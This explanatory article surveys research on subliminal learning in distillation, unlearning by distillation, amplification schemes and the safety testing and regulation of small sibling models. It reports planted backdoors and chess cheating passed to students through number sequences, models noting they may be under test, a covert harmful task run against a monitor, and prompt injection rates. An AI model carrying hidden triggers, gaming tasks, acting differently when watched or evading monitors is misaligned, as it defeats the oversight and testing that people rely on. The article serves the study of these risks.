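Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step that lowers some loss, such as one that is low when the model names owls. The student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on text of any kind. To a first approximation, this step can't increase the same loss for the student, and will reduce it if the teacher's step changed the outputs the student is matching.

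Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the core of the proof in symbols. Write Δ for the change in the teacher's weights, and *J* for the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ. A student step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs has the form

δ = η · JᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number. Multiplying this step by the teacher's change gives

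Δ · δ = η · ‖JΔ‖²

which is a square and so can't be negative. The teacher reached Δ by moving against the gradient of the owl loss, so a student step with a positive component along Δ lowers that loss too. The student also moves closer to the teacher. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that this follows for any sufficiently small step, because the squared distance between the two models changes by ‖δ‖² − 2Δ · δ.

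A hypothetical model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why the starting point matters. Its owl score is a + b and its number score is 2a − b. The teacher trains on owls, and the students train only to match the teacher's number score.

| Model | Change in a | Change in b | Change in number score | Change in owl score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Student with the same number score, 2a − b | +0.04 | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
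| Student with a different number score, a − 2b | +0.02 | −0.04 | +0.10 | −0.02 |

Both students match the teacher's numbers exactly. The student with the same structure as the teacher gains a tenth of the teacher's owl preference, and the other moves slightly away from it. In a real network, the starting weights determine how each output responds to each weight, so different starting weights have the same effect as the different formula in the last row.

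The theorem covers one small step. It does not guarantee that the student keeps moving in the same direction over thousands of steps, and it gives no minimum size for the effect.

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small image classifier, and Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the demonstration 100 times. Their network has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits, with training applied only to the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs, seeing only images of random noise.

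The student's training included no digits, yet it recognised 55% of them on average, with results ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give 10%. Kitkana and Arora then removed any part of each update that pointed towards better digit recognition. The student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy fell to 10%. The average cosine similarity between the updates and the direction of better digit recognition was only 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle, so a very weak tendency can add up over a whole training run.

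Random noise and extra outputs reveal a lot about a network's weights, and ordinary tasks may reveal much less. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then trained students to match only its outputs for digits. A narrow network picked up 41% of its teacher's confusion. Wider networks picked up less, and convolutional networks, a common design for images, picked up almost none. Each student had the same starting weights as its teacher.

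### Siblings of different sizes

A 10-billion-parameter model and a 100-billion-parameter one can't have the same starting weights, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Early results suggested that subliminal learning would not occur between models of different sizes in the same family, since the effect largely disappeared when the student had a different base model from the teacher.

Later tests did find transfer between model families, though it was weaker than within one family. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. According to the paper's review of other work,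 preferences transfer between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers.

The most relevant evidence for siblings comes from *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), which used Pythia, a family of open research models in many sizes, and OLMo, an open family with a different architecture. The researchers trained thousands of students on number sequences with varied settings, then counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the median gain among those students, in percentage points.

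| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Between the two sizes, 1,703 students beat every control, and chance would rarely have produced more than 401. The effect therefore does not require shared starting weights, but it is much smaller and less frequent without them. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to come after long training that made the students worse at ordinary text.

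On-policy distillation produced more consistent transfer. The student continued ordinary web text, and a teacher with a preference for bears supplied its next-token distribution at every position. Although Tang and colleagues removed text that mentioned bears, the student still acquired the preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia teacher and a smaller student. Unexpectedly, the 160-million-parameter model passed the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. Small models in a family normally learn from larger ones, so the weak transfer to the smallest student is mildly reassuring.

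Much of this transfer could be detected in the teacher's probabilities, though not by reading the text. The teacher ranked tokens related to its animal among its ten most likely far more often than an unaltered model did, even where the text was about something else. When Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal-name tokens from a loss that used the teacher's top ten tokens, transfer between copies of the same model dropped sharply but did not vanish. Almost no transfer remained from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one. So between sizes, the teacher's preference seems to have passed mainly through the probabilities it gave to animal names. A developer that owns the teacher could look for this in the saved probabilities, but one that checks only the text would miss it.

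Testing a teacher's behaviour is not enough to predict what it will pass on. Tang and colleagues instilled the preference in their on-policy teachers by training them on documents about bears. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the start left the teacher about as biased but substantially reduced transfer. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened transfer.

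### How fragile is the effect?

Most experiments on language models fine-tune the student with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of these matrices limits how complex a change they can make. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats passed to the student best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Ranks far above or below the best one weakened the effect, and training all of the student's weights eliminated it.

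The effect also depended on the prompt. A Qwen student trained at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. A safety test that uses a different prompt from the one in the training data could therefore miss an acquired trait, and most users might not notice it either.

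*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for both the effect and its limits. Instructing the model to love cats has nearly the same effect on its activations as adding a fixed list of values, called a steering vector. Adding the vector makes the model talk about cats, but it also changes which numbers the model writes, in ways unrelated to the meaning of "cat". A student trained on those numbers learns a similar vector because it helps predict them, and the student thereby acquires the preference for cats.

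Several results support this account. Undoing the change along the student's vector removed more than half of the acquired preference. For four animals, the vector could not make the original model name the animal, and none of those preferences passed to a student. The account also explains why preferences transfer weakly between different models, since each model represents cats differently. Vectors taken from an OLMo model made a Qwen teacher's numbers harder to predict.

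Blank and colleagues, like Nief and colleagues, saw no subliminal learning when they trained all the weights. They also saw none with plain gradient descent, which uses one learning rate for every weight. Tang and colleagues did get transfer in Pythia-160M when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent, so neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimiser is strictly necessary. But a developer that distils a small model during pre-training, as Google did with Gemma 3, trains all the weights on very varied text, and I would expect a preference hidden in number sequences to fade under those conditions. The teacher's probabilities carry a much stronger signal, so the fragility of the effect in the number experiments is less reassuring when a student learns from those probabilities.

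### Skills, planted behaviours and cheating

A fondness for owls is harmless, and a one-line instruction can produce it. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) tested more complicated behaviours, using Qwen students with the same base model as their teachers.

| Behaviour | Training data | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% before training | 59.8% | 95.2% |
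| Answering in French after a female name | Number sequences | 0.0% after male names or none | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Trying to cheat at chess | Number sequences | 10.9% before training | 58.3% | Nearly always |

The French answers are an example of a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The student's training data contained neither names nor French, but the student still learned to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name. Tests without female names would have missed this behaviour.

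The chess test measured a form of reward hacking, in which a model reaches its target by exploiting a flaw in the task. The opponent was too strong to beat fairly, so a model could win only by tampering with the game. Students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers, or from teachers altered in random ways, cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers alone does not explain the increase.

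Dubiński and colleagues also taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a skill that no model could have learned from the web. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. A student trained on the teacher's sampled text learned the right answer format but explained none of the variation. The backdoor did pass through sampled text, but this took 50 times as many sequences and reached 17.0% at best.

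A developer that uses its own teacher's logits for efficiency therefore also makes hidden traits most likely to pass to the student. But the set-ups in *Beyond Owls* favoured transfer. For the backdoor, the researchers kept only the half of the sequences most characteristic of the teacher and trained only the attention layers, which is unusual in practice. When they trained a Nemotron model on the Qwen teacher's answers, it counted letters no better than its control (9.5% against 9.3%), although the same model reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

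A trait can sometimes pass to a student even when the teacher supplies no text or probabilities. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained students only on their own outputs, each scored once by a judge model with a hidden trait. Some students picked up the trait, but the results were inconsistent across 48 combinations of student, trait and type of text. A trait and type of text that worked for one student could fail for another. This matters for developers who use a large model to grade a small one's answers.

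### How the student's origin changes the risk

The risk depends on how the developer made the small model. A student that starts from random weights shares no structure with its teacher at first. In the on-policy experiments, Pythia students taken 2,000 steps into pre-training acquired almost nothing from fully trained teachers, but those taken at 4,000 steps could acquire the preference. A random start therefore offers some protection early in training, and probably less later.

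A pruned student may start with the trait instead of learning it from training data. If the large model had the trait before pruning, the weights that produce it may be among those the student keeps. The same is true of a small model nested inside a large one. This is an inference from the method, as I know of no direct test of how well a hidden preference survives pruning.

Merging specialists of the same size, as DeepSeek did for V4, fits the theorem most closely because the teachers and the student share an origin. If one specialist had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, the student could pick up that tendency even from prompts unrelated to cheating.

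In ordinary distillation, though, the student usually picks up traits from visible examples in the training data. A teacher that gives stereotyped answers will produce some of them in the data, and one that cheats on programming tests will produce cheating solutions, which stay in the data unless a filter catches them. The student learns from these examples whatever its starting weights. For models of different sizes in the same family, visible examples are probably a larger risk than hidden transmission. Developers can reduce this risk by checking the data, at least for problems they already know to look for.

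### Unlearning through distillation

The dependence on starting weights can also be useful. Developers sometimes want to remove a capability from a trained model, such as knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Unlearning methods usually try to do this by fine-tuning the model until it performs badly on the unwanted subject. But a little further training on that subject often restores the capability, which shows that the method suppressed it without removing it.

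Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model can behave almost exactly as if it had never learned a language and still relearn it quickly. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its next-token distributions almost exactly matched the oracle's, on Korean text as well as English. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to match the oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

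An oracle is rarely available, since it requires retraining on perfectly filtered data. So they replaced it with an ordinary model whose Korean they had suppressed, and distilled that model into a new network:

1. Fine-tune the original model to suppress the unwanted capability. One method trains it to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it sees Korean.
2. Set the weights of a student with the same architecture at random.
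3. Train the student to match the suppressed model on unlabelled pre-training text, using forward KL.

The students relearned Korean far more slowly than their teachers, in which it had been suppressed, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. The same was true of multiplication and division in a model trained to keep only addition and subtraction. The students' resistance to relearning depended on how well the suppression had worked in their teachers. In arithmetic, the weakest teacher's student was less resistant than the best teacher's. The weakest teacher kept 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the unwanted operations, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best.

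The likely explanation is that fine-tuning changes what a model does with its knowledge but leaves most of the weights that encode it unchanged, so relearning only has to reverse a small change. A new student gets only the teacher's outputs, not its weights. If the teacher gives every token the same probability on Korean text, the student can't learn Korean from those outputs. Students trained only on harmless text can fail to learn their teacher's refusals for much the same reason.

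Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model only partly and then repairing it by distillation. They call this UNDO. Each weight of the student starts at

θ = (1 − α) · θ(suppressed) + α · β · N

where *N* is a random number, α sets how much of the old weight to replace, and β sets the size of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a random draw of 0.20 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.212. At α = 0 the student is an exact copy of the suppressed model. With α and β both at 1, it is completely random.

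Larger values of α made the unwanted capability harder to relearn but lengthened the repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining needed and labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data. But these compute figures count training steps, which leaves out the compute used to run the teacher. Here the teacher is as large as the student, so running it adds about a third to the arithmetic of each step. If the steps are otherwise equal, the range becomes roughly 80% to 107%, and most of the saving in compute disappears. The saving in labels remains and may matter more, because labelling trillions of tokens is very hard.

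A developer that already plans to distil a teacher into a small, randomly initialised sibling would have little extra work to do, because it would only need to suppress the capability in the teacher first. That makes the method attractive for model families, but there is some doubt about how well it would work there, because the students in the experiments were as large as their teachers and most of the models were tiny.

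The most realistic test used Gemma 2 2B and questions about hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. UNDO with an α of 0.25 made that knowledge harder to relearn, but the model's score on MMLU, the test of academic subjects, fell by 4.88% on average. Some other methods had a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and MMLU score. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect they trained the model too little, since the repair used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's pre-training.

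The student's starting point would matter in a frontier family too. A student pruned from the suppressed model would keep many of its weights, and probably some of the hidden knowledge. A student that had already been pre-trained normally, like those DeepSeek trained on R1's text, would still contain knowledge from its own pre-training data, however carefully the developer had removed that knowledge from the teacher.

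### Does a faster imitation keep the alignment of what it copies?

Years before these experiments, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an AI training method that depends on distillation preserving good behaviour. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising the method, presents it as a way to reach top performance while keeping a system aligned with its user's interests.

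The scheme alternates between two operations. In amplification, a person works with many copies of the current AI model, for instance by splitting a hard question into parts and giving one part to each copy. The team can do more than any single copy, but it is slow and expensive. In distillation, a new model learns to imitate the whole team at a fraction of the cost. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the scheme, writes the process as

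A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

where *H* is the person and A[n] is the model after *n* rounds.

The case for the scheme resembles a proof by induction. The first model is simple enough to trust. If a trustworthy person working with trustworthy models makes a trustworthy team, and if distillation preserves that property, then every later model is trustworthy too, however capable it becomes. Both conditions have to hold almost perfectly. If each round independently had a 1% chance of losing the property, the chance of keeping it through 100 rounds would be only about 37%.

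The main objection in the critique is that "preserving alignment" is not well defined. A model may behave well only because it is too weak to do harm. For example, a model that can't find security flaws will never exploit them, even if it would do so given the ability. A more capable successor might then behave badly even though nothing went wrong in the copying, because the original had no robust good behaviour to copy. Christiano answers that he is optimistic for a different reason, which is that nothing in the process pushes the models towards misalignment. Critics reply that this assumes developers can keep such pressures out of training, which is the hard part of the problem.

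The distillation experiments bear on the narrower question of whether the copying itself is safe. The bilingual model matched the oracle's outputs almost exactly but could still easily relearn Korean, so close imitation does not show that two models would respond alike to further training. The students that learned to cheat at chess from number sequences are harder to reconcile with Christiano's answer, because their training neither rewarded cheating nor included examples of it. The tendency came from the teacher's own disposition, so it would be a problem for the scheme only if some earlier model had already gone wrong.

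Distillation within a commercial family differs from Christiano's scheme in that the student is normally weaker than its teacher, so good behaviour that depended on the teacher's lack of ability is less likely to break down in the student. But small models are cheap to run in large numbers, and developers already sell them as subagents that work in teams under a larger model. Such a team is a form of amplification, and a small model that behaves well alone may not behave well in a team.

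## Are small models tested and regulated separately from their larger siblings?

Developers separately test how a small model behaves, including whether it refuses harmful requests. For the most dangerous capabilities, they often test the small model lightly or rely on results from a larger sibling. Whether the main frontier AI laws cover a model depends on how much computation went into training it, so a small student can fall outside rules that cover its teacher.

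### Claude Haiku 4.5 against Sonnet and Opus

For its *System Card* (2025) on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic ran many of the same tests on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, the larger models then on sale. The figures below are percentages for the models without extra product safeguards, and "cheating" means reward hacking.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 99.38 | 99.29 | 98.76 |
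| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Refusals of malicious coding requests | 69.39 | 66.94 | Not reported |
| Cheating on coding tasks that tempt models to cheat | 6 | 1 | 14 |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 30 | 53 | 80 |
| The same, when told not to cheat | 23 | 20 | 45 |
| Resisting hidden instructions while using a computer | 72.2 | 78.0 | Not reported |
| Right answers to bias questions that state the answer | 71.2 | 82.2 | 90.7 |

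Haiku's score on plain harmful requests was within the margin of error of Sonnet's. Haiku cheated less than Opus on every coding test, but more than Sonnet on the tasks chosen because earlier models had cheated on them. Its low score on the bias questions looks more like weak reading comprehension than prejudice, since its errors showed almost no lean towards stereotypes.

Anthropic also used Sonnet 4.5 to test Haiku for deception, cooperation with misuse and other misbehaviour in 830 simulated conversations. Haiku scored slightly better than Sonnet overall. But in 9% of the conversations Haiku wrote that it might be in a test, over three times the rate for Opus 4.1. A model may behave better when it detects a test than it would in real use, so Anthropic was not confident that Haiku was better behaved than Sonnet.

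Anthropic skipped its interpretability investigation, which looks for warning signs in a model's internal activations, to save that effort for more capable models. It also skipped trials with human participants and did not have experts try to extract dangerous biological knowledge from the model.

### The siblings of 2026

A year later, Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 and its siblings as agents, which are models that act through software instead of only answering questions. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. In the covert task, the model had to do its assigned job and secretly do something harmful, while a second model monitored it for harmful actions. The cyber figures come from *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026), and the rest come from Anthropic.

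| Test | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful coding requests | 84.3% | 85.2% | 81.0% |
| Refused harmful computer tasks | 82.6% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Prompt injection succeeded within 15 attempts | 7.1% | Lower than Haiku | 1.0% |
| Covert task succeeded, reasoning hidden from the monitor | 6% | Lower than Opus | 49% |
| Completed multi-stage cyber operations | 3.3% | 46.1% | 67.6% |

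The three models refuse harmful requests at similar rates. Haiku's 3.1-point lead on computer tasks amounts to three or four of the 112 tasks. The models differ much more in what they can do and in how easily attackers can mislead them.

Haiku is more vulnerable to prompt injection when it operates a computer through its screen than the overall figure suggests. Attackers succeeded in 24.4% of those scenarios, compared with 4.0% of scenarios using other tools and 0.2% of coding scenarios. Anthropic sells Haiku for browser use, which is similar to operating a computer this way. The success rate depends heavily on the attack, since a separate attacker trained against earlier Claude models succeeded in fewer than one in a thousand attempts. Pogorelec also reports that Haiku got worse on long conversations about weapons when used without a system prompt, and that it still had weaknesses on self-harm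 and eating disorders.

Smaller Claude models are safer than larger ones on some measures and less safe on others. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5, from an earlier generation, was less aligned than the Opus and Mythos models, meaning that it behaved less as the company intends. In about 4,100 simulated sessions, Opus 5.5 misled users less than Sonnet 5.5 on most of the behaviours Anthropic measured. But Sonnet 5.5 was more likely than Opus to stick to what it believed when users or instructions pressed it to say something else.

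In August 2026, OpenAI published side-by-side figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Luna. They show the percentage of each model's responses that did not break OpenAI's content rules, on prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly.

| Category | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Extremism | 90.6 | 92.5 |
| Hate | 98.2 | 96.5 |
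| Self-harm | 93.4 | 93.2 |
| Gore | 76.5 | 86.5 |
| Sexual content | 91.4 | 97.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 92.2 | 96.6 |

Sol and Luna each outscored the other in four categories, though Luna's leads are larger. OpenAI checked whether the new models differed significantly from their predecessor, but not from each other. On a set of images and text about extremism, Luna scored slightly lower than Sol, at 93.0% against 95.0%. OpenAI gives no separate prompt injection score for Luna, but states that both models matched their predecessors.

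The siblings differ more in factual accuracy. Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on each of OpenAI's three prompt sets. Luna's reduction was similar on the set of medical, legal and financial questions, but only about 30% on the other two.

Google's published tests are less useful for comparing siblings. Google DeepMind compares Gemini 3.5 Flash mainly with the previous small model, Gemini 3 Flash, and reports, for example, a 3.9% reduction in violations of its content rules on text. Its specialist testers also compared Flash with the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro on some issues outside those rules and found no egregious problems, but Google gives no scores for that comparison. Customers therefore can't tell whether Flash or Pro breaks the content rules less often.

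### Why the gaps do not measure distillation

A gap between siblings on a safety test, like a gap in benchmark scores, reflects all their differences, including ability. Haiku 5.5 rarely completed the covert task, partly because it often declined to try (behaviour) and partly because the monitor caught most of its attempts (skill), and the 6% figure doesn't separate the two.

Post-training can change a model far more than its size does. Haiku 4.5 refused 66.6% of harmful coding requests and Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3%, while the current siblings in the table differ by at most 4.2 points on that test. Developers also choose different thresholds for refusal in different models. Of the models Anthropic compared at the release of Opus 5.5, Opus 5.5 refused malicious agent requests least often and helped with legitimate security work most often, according to its *System Card* (2026). That pattern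 could as easily reflect a choice of threshold as a failure to learn.

Product safeguards can reverse the models' ranking, so results measured only with safeguards can make the smaller model itself seem harder to attack. Without safeguards, Haiku 4.5 resisted 72.2% of the prompt injections in the computer test, and Sonnet 4.5 resisted 78.0%. With an added classifier, a separate program that looks for attacks, Haiku resisted 92.4% and Sonnet 82.6%.

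Anthropic has disclosed that both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained, at an early stage, on some data that included reasoning text written by earlier models. This is distillation from text in the sense used here, though Anthropic doesn't name the earlier models. Because both Haiku and Sonnet had this kind of data, it can't explain why one of them cheats more on a coding test.

None of these system cards includes results for an otherwise identical model trained without a teacher, so they don't isolate the effect of distillation. The laboratory experiments on refusals do include such controls, but for much smaller models.

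### How developers reason from the large model to the small one

When Google released Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025, it did not report a separate assessment of the model's most dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind had already tested Gemini 3 Pro and found that it reached none of its "critical capability levels", the points at which Google's policy calls for extra protections. Flash was less capable than Pro, so Google concluded that Flash was unlikely to reach them either.

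This argument is sound if its premises are true, because a model weaker than one below the threshold must also be below it. But the model has to be weaker at what the threshold measures, and a lower average score on ordinary benchmarks doesn't guarantee that.

Five months later, Google could no longer say simply that the small model was less capable, because Gemini 3.5 Flash beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on several tests of practical work. Flash scored 83.6% to Pro's 78.2% on MCP Atlas, which tests tasks that use many software tools, and was rated 1656 to Pro's 1314 on GDPval-AA. Google instead said that Flash had no material increase in the capabilities relevant to severe risks, and again relied on 3.1 Pro's results. Because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached an alert level for cyberattacks, Google ran additional cyber tests on Flash and found it below the critical level.

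The extra cyber tests were the right response. Google mentions assessments of the other risks but publishes no figures for Flash, so outsiders have to trust that skill at long software tasks doesn't carry over to tasks such as planning laboratory work.

Anthropic uses similar reasoning but supplies more of the evidence. Because Haiku 5.5 is not at the frontier, Anthropic tested it on chemical and biological weapons with automated tests only, and left out tests that involve human experts and participants. On four tests of whether a model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, Haiku scored about the same as or higher than Sonnet 5 and lower than Opus 5. Anthropic calls the threshold for this ability CB-1, treats Haiku as having reached it, and applies safeguards to match. It argued that Haiku had not reached the higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns new weapons, because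 three stronger models had not reached it.

The small model needs some testing of its own. Without it, nobody would have known that Haiku beat both Opus 5 and the larger Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Haiku was poor at using those predictions to design new sequences and struggled with longer research tasks, so Anthropic's conclusion still seems reasonable.

Anthropic's company-wide assessments have the same structure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, builds its case about misaligned models around Mythos 5 and a model called Model 2. That case starts on page 17, while the section on all other models starts on page 75 and ends by page 76. Such a short section makes sense only if most of the argument also applies to the other models.

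In its summary for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic acknowledges that a less capable model can still cause harm by acting in ways the company did not intend. For example, a model too weak to invent a weapon can still mishandle a customer's files. Anthropic does not rely on Haiku's limited capability alone to assess this risk, which it rates as low after testing the model on the covert task.

When one model's risk assessment relies on another's, it also has to be reviewed if the other changes. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 cited the company's finding that the more capable Fable 5 posed "very low" alignment risk, and added that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk to low after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

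OpenAI gave less weight to size in August. In cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, it treated both Sol and Luna as "High" capability, its label for models that need strong safeguards against severe harm. It used the same safeguards for both. This avoids having to decide whether Luna is weak enough for an exemption, but it may restrict users more than Luna's abilities justify.

### When is lighter testing reasonable?

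A small model's weaker capability is a good reason to skip an expensive test if the test measures only whether the model can do something very difficult. If Opus can't replace a skilled weapons researcher, and Haiku is worse at each part of that work, a trial with human experts will probably reveal little about Haiku. The cheap automated tests are still worth running, partly to check that Haiku really is worse at each part.

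A small model's lower ability is a poor reason to skip tests of its behaviour. A model needs very little skill to encourage someone's eating disorder, invent a medical fact or obey instructions hidden in a web page. Lower ability can make some such failures more likely, as it may have done when Haiku 4.5 misread the bias questions.

The Haiku 4.5 card relies on more than a comparison of abilities. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Haiku's suspicion of being tested was hiding urgent problems, partly because its interpretability audit of the "similar" Sonnet 4.5 had been encouraging. That audit is evidence about Haiku, since the two models probably shared much of their post-training. But models trained in similar ways can still differ internally, and a student can acquire a planted behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger. Repeating at least part of the audit would be safer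 when a student has a new teacher or is trained by a new method.

Low prices also make small models harder to assess, because tests normally compare models over the same number of attempts, while users compare them at the same cost. For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, Opus 5.5 costs 40 times as much per token as Haiku 5.5. If Haiku had an independent 3.3% chance of completing a cyber operation on each attempt, it would succeed at least once in 40 attempts 74% of the time, which is more than Opus's 67.6%.

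The real advantage of repeated attempts is much smaller, because Haiku would probably fail most of those challenges however often it tried. Long operations can also exceed the limit for the lowest price. Still, a developer that cites a low success rate to justify lighter safeguards should check how that rate grows with more attempts. Pogorelec reports that Haiku's cyber safeguards allow more defensive work than Sonnet's but still block penetration testing and other techniques that attackers are more likely to use.

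### The European Code of Practice

The European Union has made reasoning from a large model to a small one a formal rule in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers can voluntarily use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

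Under the Code, a developer can classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has normally been through a full risk assessment. It has to meet three main conditions:

1. The developer doesn't foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant, inexpensive benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.
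3. The developer knows of no difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies, uses or safeguards that could increase the risk.

The developer can then skip evaluation by independent outsiders for that risk, but it still has to assess the model itself.

The developer makes this judgement separately for each risk, which suits small models. Haiku 5.5 might qualify on cyberattacks, where it is far behind Opus 5.5, if its lighter safeguards don't offset the difference. On biological weapons, the developer would have to explain Haiku 5.5's better RNA predictions before the model could qualify. Sharing a teacher, or even weights, is not enough, because the third condition also covers safeguards and tendencies.

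### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in it.

Under SB 53, a model's training compute includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. A small fine-tuning run on a covered model therefore produces another covered model. The text does not mention distillation. A teacher does not naturally count as a "preceding" model that the developer has modified, unless the student also starts from the teacher's weights.

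The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made from one of these by "knowledge distillation" if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The bill defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

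Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it much closer to California's law. It is uncertain whether the distillation clause survived, so a developer would have to check the amended definition. If the clause was removed, New York probably treats a student model much as California does. If it remains, its wording still leaves gaps, because on-policy distillation may not count as "supervised learning", and a student that completes 3% of the cyber operations its teacher can do may not have similar capabilities.

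### A cheap student of a covered teacher

Suppose a teacher uses 500 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 40 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, its training took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to meet the compute threshold in all three laws. The student has 10 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²³ operations. Running the teacher over those 10 trillion tokens takes another 10²⁵ operations, about 17 times as many as training the student.

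The dollar figures below assume chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour. The New York column uses the clause from June 2025.

| Student and what counts | Operations | EU: over 10²⁵? | California: over 10²⁶? | New York: over $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, student's training only | 0.06 × 10²⁵ | No | No | No, about $0.8 million |
| Random start, plus the teacher's predictions | 1.06 × 10²⁵ | Yes, narrowly | No | Yes, about $15 million |
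| Cut from the teacher, counting its training | Over 12 × 10²⁵ | Probably | Probably | Depends on which costs count |

In Europe, whether a student model reaches the AI Act's compute threshold for systemic risk can depend on whether the compute used to generate its teacher's predictions counts toward its training total. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, include synthetic data generation in that total, along with other methods meant to improve a model before release. Predictions saved for a student seem to fit that description, even though the teacher writes no text. It is less clear how to count them if four students share one saved set. A general-purpose student below the threshold would still need a public summary of its training content, and the Commission could still designate it as having systemic risk.

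California's law would probably not cover a student trained from random starting weights, no matter how the developer counted the teacher's predictions, but it probably would cover a pruned student of the same size, because pruning produces a modified version of a covered model. Two small models with the same teacher, and perhaps the same abilities, would then be treated differently because of where their weights came from.

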